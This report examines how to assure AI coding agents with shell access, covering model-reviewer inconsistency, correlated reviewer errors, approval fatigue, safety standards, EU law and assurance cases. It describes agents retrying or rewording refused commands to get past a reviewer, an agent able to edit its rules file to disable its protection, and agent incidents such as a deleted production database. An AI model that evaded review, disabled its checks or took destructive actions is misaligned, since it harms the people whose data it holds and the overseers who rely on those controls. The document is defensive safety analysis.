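A model reviewer can give different verdicts on the same command. Most measurements of this inconsistency come from models that compare two written answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four such models ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on 5 to 10% across the benchmarks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rates of two older, smaller models from 13–14% to 2.8% and 7.9%.

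A model's verdicts change between runs mainly in difficult cases. Yan had a model label each of 20 software tools ten times by what the tool could do. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels changed for five of the ten difficult ones. A model approver is probably consistent about `ls` but may not be about an ambiguous deletion.

An agent that tries again after a refusal may get the same command through on a later attempt. A harness can store the refusal and apply it whenever the agent repeats the command, but a reworded command would get a new verdict. Claude Code limits the number of attempts by falling back on the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

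### Why two reviewers may not be much better than one

Adding a second reviewer seems to multiply the protection. If each misses 10% of harmful commands, it is tempting to conclude that both will miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If both tend to overlook the position of `-delete`, a faulty command that gets past one will probably get past the other. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their errors,

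P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 0.01 + 0.0504, or about 6%. Out of 1,000 harmful commands, about 60 would get through, compared with 10 if ρ were 0.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The task was again to pick the better of two answers, so the correlation for shell commands may differ. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different companies' models hardly helped, because the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer. Both studies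 found more overlap among accurate models.

Anthropic's published counts show how often a person and a model both miss a dangerous command. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so both missed 110. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the model also seem to have been hard for people.

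A model can catch mistakes in its own output. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed code they had written that a solver had proved vulnerable, and they recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. But a reviewer with different evidence, such as a list of the files a command deleted in a trial run, may add more than another reviewer that sees only the same text.

### Which commands need a person

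Some argue that harnesses should ask a person only about the few actions that nobody can undo, because hundreds of routine prompts exhaust a person's attention before the important one arrives. Sandboxes, trial runs and model reviewers can handle the rest. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It made auto mode the default but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

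Others hold that people should continue to approve routine commands, and not only because the law may require oversight. The user knows things that a model reviewer doesn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. And a harness that requests approval only for irreversible actions has to recognise them, which Waghmare and Sufi found difficult even for a fixed list of tools.

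There is also some evidence that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's study, a second group received only ten prompts because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who judged all 18. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. However, the study took participants about 11 minutes and showed them at most 18 prompts, probably too few for much fatigue to build up.

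The case for reserving approval for selected actions is stronger for coding agents that run hundreds of commands a day. The opposing argument depends on careful review, but few reviewers are still careful by the twentieth prompt, and even fewer by the fiftieth. Routine approval makes more sense for an assistant that takes a dozen consequential actions a day, each described in plain words.

If the harness keeps deleted files for a week, a program or a model can approve the `find` command in the nightly log clean-up, because a mistake would only take some time to repair. A person should approve a request to delete a volume at a hosting company, and the approval prompt should name the database that the volume holds.

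## Assurance requirements for models with shell or system access

The more damage an agent could do, the more checking it needs. Other industries have long followed this principle, including in the standards DO-178C for aircraft software and IEC 61508 for industrial control systems. Both are designed for software that stays the same once engineers have approved it, but a model with a shell writes new commands every time it runs.

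### Aircraft software

DO-178C, published in 2011, sorts aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way to get software approved. Manufacturers may propose another method, but few do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
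| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the requirements are consistent. At levels A to C, developers also have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level, so developers don't have to prove the one-in-a-billion figures that Butler and Finelli showed can't be tested.

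The correct `find` command deletes a file if its name ends in `.log` and it is old enough. Under the level A test rule, a tester must show that each condition matters, which takes a file that meets both, one that fails only on age and one that fails only on name. The example files `old.log`, `today.log` and `index.db` cover these cases in that order. The faulty variant deletes all three, so it fails the tests for `today.log` and `index.db`.

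No developer could take a language model through this process. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and none of them traces back to a requirement. Full test coverage would be easy to reach but would show little about the model's behaviour, because the program that runs the model does much the same arithmetic whatever text it is given.

A model can still write aircraft code during development. Under DO-178C, a tool needs its own approval, called qualification, only if engineers rely on its output without verifying it as they would a colleague's code. The previous edition allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, but in 2003 the FAA told its staff that a tool whose output varied could count as deterministic if its developer showed that every variation was correct.

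An agent's command may run seconds after the model writes it, so verification has to be automatic. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how an aircraft can use a complex function that nobody has fully verified, as long as a simpler, verified monitor can switch to a safe backup. In a shell agent, the monitor would be the harness's checker, and the backup would be to refuse the command. Refusing is usually safe on a server, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

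The checker is a fixed program, so it could in principle meet DO-178C even though the model can't. Deciding what it should check is harder. An aircraft monitor can compare the bank angle with a limit, but no instrument measures whether a user wanted to keep a file.

### Industrial control

IEC 61508 fits agents better, because it distinguishes a machine's ordinary controller from the safety functions that protect people when the controller fails, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how often it may fail and how rigorously engineers have to develop it. If a function is needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 requires it to fail less than one time in ten when needed. Each further level is ten times stricter.

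Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 100,000 would destroy something important. That makes 0.73 harmful commands a year. If the company will accept one such loss in 1,000 years, the largest share of harmful commands that the guard may miss is

0.001 / 0.73 ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 730, which falls within SIL 2. If the guard did as well as auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, the company would suffer a loss about every 12 years, and the guard would narrowly miss even SIL 1.

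A good test score would not be enough for a SIL, because the standard also covers development methods. Its table of software design techniques recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry addresses a narrower use than reviewing commands, but it suggests an assessor would be reluctant to accept a language model as the guard.

The standard also limits the reliability that engineers can claim for the controller. Unless they develop it as a safety system, they can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. By analogy, even a model with an excellent test record would need separate protection. That protection has to be independent of the controller, but an agent that can edit its harness's rules file could disable its own protection.

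Any change to a safety function also requires a new analysis of its effects. This is manageable for a fixed checker or a sandbox policy, but much harder for a hosted model reviewer that the provider may update at any time.

### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act is the main binding law here, but it doesn't specifically regulate shell access. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by purpose. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that serves as a safety component in an electricity network would therefore be high-risk, while one that tidies logs for a car rental company normally would not. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has issued draft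 guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text. Three of its articles matter most for agents.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Sampling doesn't prevent compliance, because the harness can log each command whether or not the model would generate it again. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. If `/srv/app/logs` held the records of a high-risk system, even the correct `find` command would violate this requirement, because it deletes them after about a month.

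Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. The article doesn't require approval of every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. A company that relied on approval prompts would have to explain why its reviewers do better than Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

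Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A model that samples can meet this consistency requirement because it concerns the level of performance, which can stay steady even when the wording varies. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. Article 15 also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Article 9 calls for tests against probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, which would make little sense if only deterministic systems could comply.

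A sampling model can therefore meet the Act in principle. Nobody can yet say what level is sufficient, because the Act requires an "appropriate" one and leaves the methods of measurement to later work. The Act's duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already apply, but they cover the model itself, not a customer's decision to give it a password to a production system.

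### Advice from governments and industry

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. According to the document, identical prompts can lead to different actions because of the model's randomness, its context or changes in its surroundings, which complicates reproducibility and assurance.

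The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person join them when the stakes are high.

The agencies recommend that harnesses hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it, which applies almost word for word to the log-file request. In their example, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write anywhere, so it deletes evidence that investigators might need. Under this recommendation, the nightly clean-up would need approval even if the command were correct. A company could avoid that by using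 a fixed, scheduled script instead, and the agencies suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the programme began in February and covers security, identity and how agents work together. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also asked the public for information on securing agents. The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative includes testing and assurance methods. The firm expects the results to influence purchasing requirements and possibly regulators, so voluntary standards could become hard to avoid.

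The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, publishes a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it. The fifth risk, unexpected code execution, covers agents that generate or run unsafe commands "without proper isolation or review". The PocketOS deletion fits better under the second and third risks, which cover misuse of legitimate tools and of inherited credentials. The list helps developers check for hazards they have overlooked, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

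The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives more concrete advice in *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), which recommends treating the model as "an untrusted advisor" and leaving execution to the program around it. It also recommends that a person approve any code that changes data or calls an outside service, and that the log record who approved it. Applied literally, this would require an approval prompt for almost every useful thing a coding agent does, which risks causing the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

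### A proposal to make developers liable

In the United States, three members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

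Liability would cover cases that no technical rule anticipates, because it depends on the harm rather than on which check failed. Its scope would depend on how "third party" is defined. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from a Claude model, had no part in running it. PocketOS chose to use the agent that deleted its database, but the rental businesses that lost access to their bookings did not.

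Such a law would also give developers a reason to keep good records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. A careless developer might conclude that records would increase its exposure and keep fewer of them, unless the law also requires them.

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
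|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted route to mandatory approval of aircraft software |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a regulator, law or contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Guidance from the six agencies | Advice |
| NIST's agent initiative | Voluntary standards in preparation |
| OWASP's list | Advice |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill |

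An ordinary company that gives a coding agent shell access today faces few binding rules written for that decision. General law still applies, including contract and data protection law, but the company mostly has to decide for itself what would justify the access.

### An assurance case for a coding agent

One way to make that decision is to write an assurance case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer states a top claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. British regulators made such cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

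Suppose a coding agent works on the server that holds `/srv/app/logs`, with a free shell and the same 73,000 commands a year. The top claim could be:

*With this model, harness and configuration, the agent will cause fewer than one unrecoverable loss of data in 1,000 years of operation.*

The claim names the configuration because a new model or harness would need new evidence. Five claims support it.

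| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can emit | Any command, but at most one in 100,000 is harmful | 300,000 independent test runs without a harmful command | Prompts unlike the tests, including attacks |
| What can run | Every action passes a reviewer that stops 89% of harmful ones | Recall test; proof that the harness runs only the approved text | Mistakes that the recall test didn't include |
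| What can be changed | Only files in `/srv/app/logs` | Sandbox policy; failed attempts to write or connect elsewhere; a list of every credential in reach | Damage inside that directory; flaws in the sandbox |
| What can be undone | Any deletion or overwrite, for a week | 300 successful restore drills; backups that the agent can't reach | Mistakes that nobody notices within a week |
| What is recorded | Every prompt, command, verdict and file change | Comparison with the operating system's own records | Effects on outside systems |

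The second claim needs care, because "every action" has to include file edits, the gap that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode.

By the rule of three, 300,000 clean runs support a bound of about one harmful command in 100,000, and 300 clean drills support a failure rate of at most 1% for restoring a file. If the failures are independent, the expected number of unrecoverable losses a year is

0.73 × 0.11 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0008

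This is just below the target of 0.001. No single measure comes close by itself, which is the main argument for combining them.

The result depends heavily on an assumption in the fourth claim. The drills show that the company can restore a file if someone asks for it in time. Suppose nobody notices one mistaken deletion in ten until the week is over. The expected number of losses becomes

0.73 × 0.11 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

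or about one in 114 years, nearly nine times the target. Further work on the model or the reviewer would be an expensive way to make up the difference. The company could instead keep deleted files for three months, or have a program compare each night's deletions with what the user asked for. The records from the fifth claim make that comparison possible. They don't prevent any harm by themselves, but they determine how soon someone finds it.

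Independence is the other weak assumption. A vague request may lead the reviewer to decide wrongly that the user wanted a deletion, and may also keep the user from noticing it. The three factors would then rise together. The 89% may also not apply to the mistakes this model actually makes.

The top claim covers only the loss of data. If the agent reads a password and sends it to an outside service, restoring files won't help. The company would need a second case for disclosure, based on what the agent can read and contact.

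### Two other machines

The same five claims need very different evidence on a disposable test machine and on a production database.

| Subject | Disposable test machine | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can emit | No restriction | Calls to a few typed tools; no free shell |
| What can run | Anything | Reads from permitted tables; changes only after a trial on a copy and a person's approval |
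| What can be changed | Only the machine itself | Named tables, with credentials that can't delete the database or its backups |
| What can be undone | Everything, by rebuilding the machine | Recent changes, from backups held under a separate account |
| What is recorded | Enough to find bugs | Everything, on a system the agent can't write to |

For the test machine, the case depends almost entirely on the third claim. If the machine holds no real data, no secrets and no route to anything else, the faulty `find` command wastes only a few minutes. The company can skip the sampling tests and the reviewer. It should instead prove that the machine is isolated, including from internal services, and look for configuration mistakes like those in Anthropic's evaluations.

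The safety case for the test machine covers only what happens on that machine. If the company later installs the agent's code on a live server, that code needs its own review, because a mistake that was harmless in the test could destroy real data.

Restricted credentials are the main protection for the production database. A token without deletion rights would have protected PocketOS's. Backups need separate credentials, because an agent that can delete both the database and its backups can make the fourth claim false with one mistake. A restore drill on a full-size copy should also measure how long recovery takes, since a company that recovers everything after 30 hours has still lost a day's business.

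Some database work can't be undone, such as a change that sends payment instructions to a bank. The fourth claim then can't be counted, and the guard has to reach the target alone. As calculated earlier, it may miss only about one harmful command in 730. To show that with 95% confidence, the guard would have to catch every one of roughly 2,200 harmful commands. If one in 100,000 of the model's commands is harmful, the model would have to write about 220 million commands to produce that many by itself. A tester would have to invent harmful commands or provoke the model into writing them, and nobody could be sure that the guard would do equally well on real ones.

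### Whether any case is enough for irreversible actions

Engineers and officials disagree about whether a company can ever justify giving an agent the power to do serious harm that nobody can reverse.

Those who think a model with shell or system access can be assured can point out that IEC 61508 has never required a trustworthy controller. A chemical plant can run on ordinary control software because separate safety functions are there to keep a fault from causing an explosion. On this view, the model's randomness doesn't matter as long as the limits around it hold, and engineers already know how to verify limits. Proponents can also point out that companies give database administrators full access, even though nobody can list what an administrator might type and no administrator could pass DO-178C.

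The comparison with human administrators has limits. An administrator makes far fewer changes than an agent and can be fired for a bad one. Administrators also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas agents that run the same model may all make the same one.

The six agencies write that gaps in existing evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is not entirely clear, because a task's risk depends partly on the controls. Deleting a volume through Railway's API was high-risk when the deletion happened immediately, but the same request is much less dangerous with a 48-hour delay.

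Some safety engineers distrust assurance cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was complete. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that anyone asked to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. She developed a method called STPA, which starts from possible losses and works out how the whole system, including its operators, could cause them. The agencies recommend STPA for agents. A company could use it to find the hazards and then write an assurance case showing how it has dealt with each one. This would at least make it harder to leave out the awkward ones.

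The argument from industrial control is convincing where the guard can detect the dangerous state. A sandbox can check whether a path lies outside `/srv/app/logs`, and a hosting company can refuse any deletion that lacks a second signature. But when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes disastrous, the argument fails because the guard has to determine what the user wants. For those actions, the available evidence supports letting an agent prepare the change, but not yet letting it take the final step without a person's approval or a delay.
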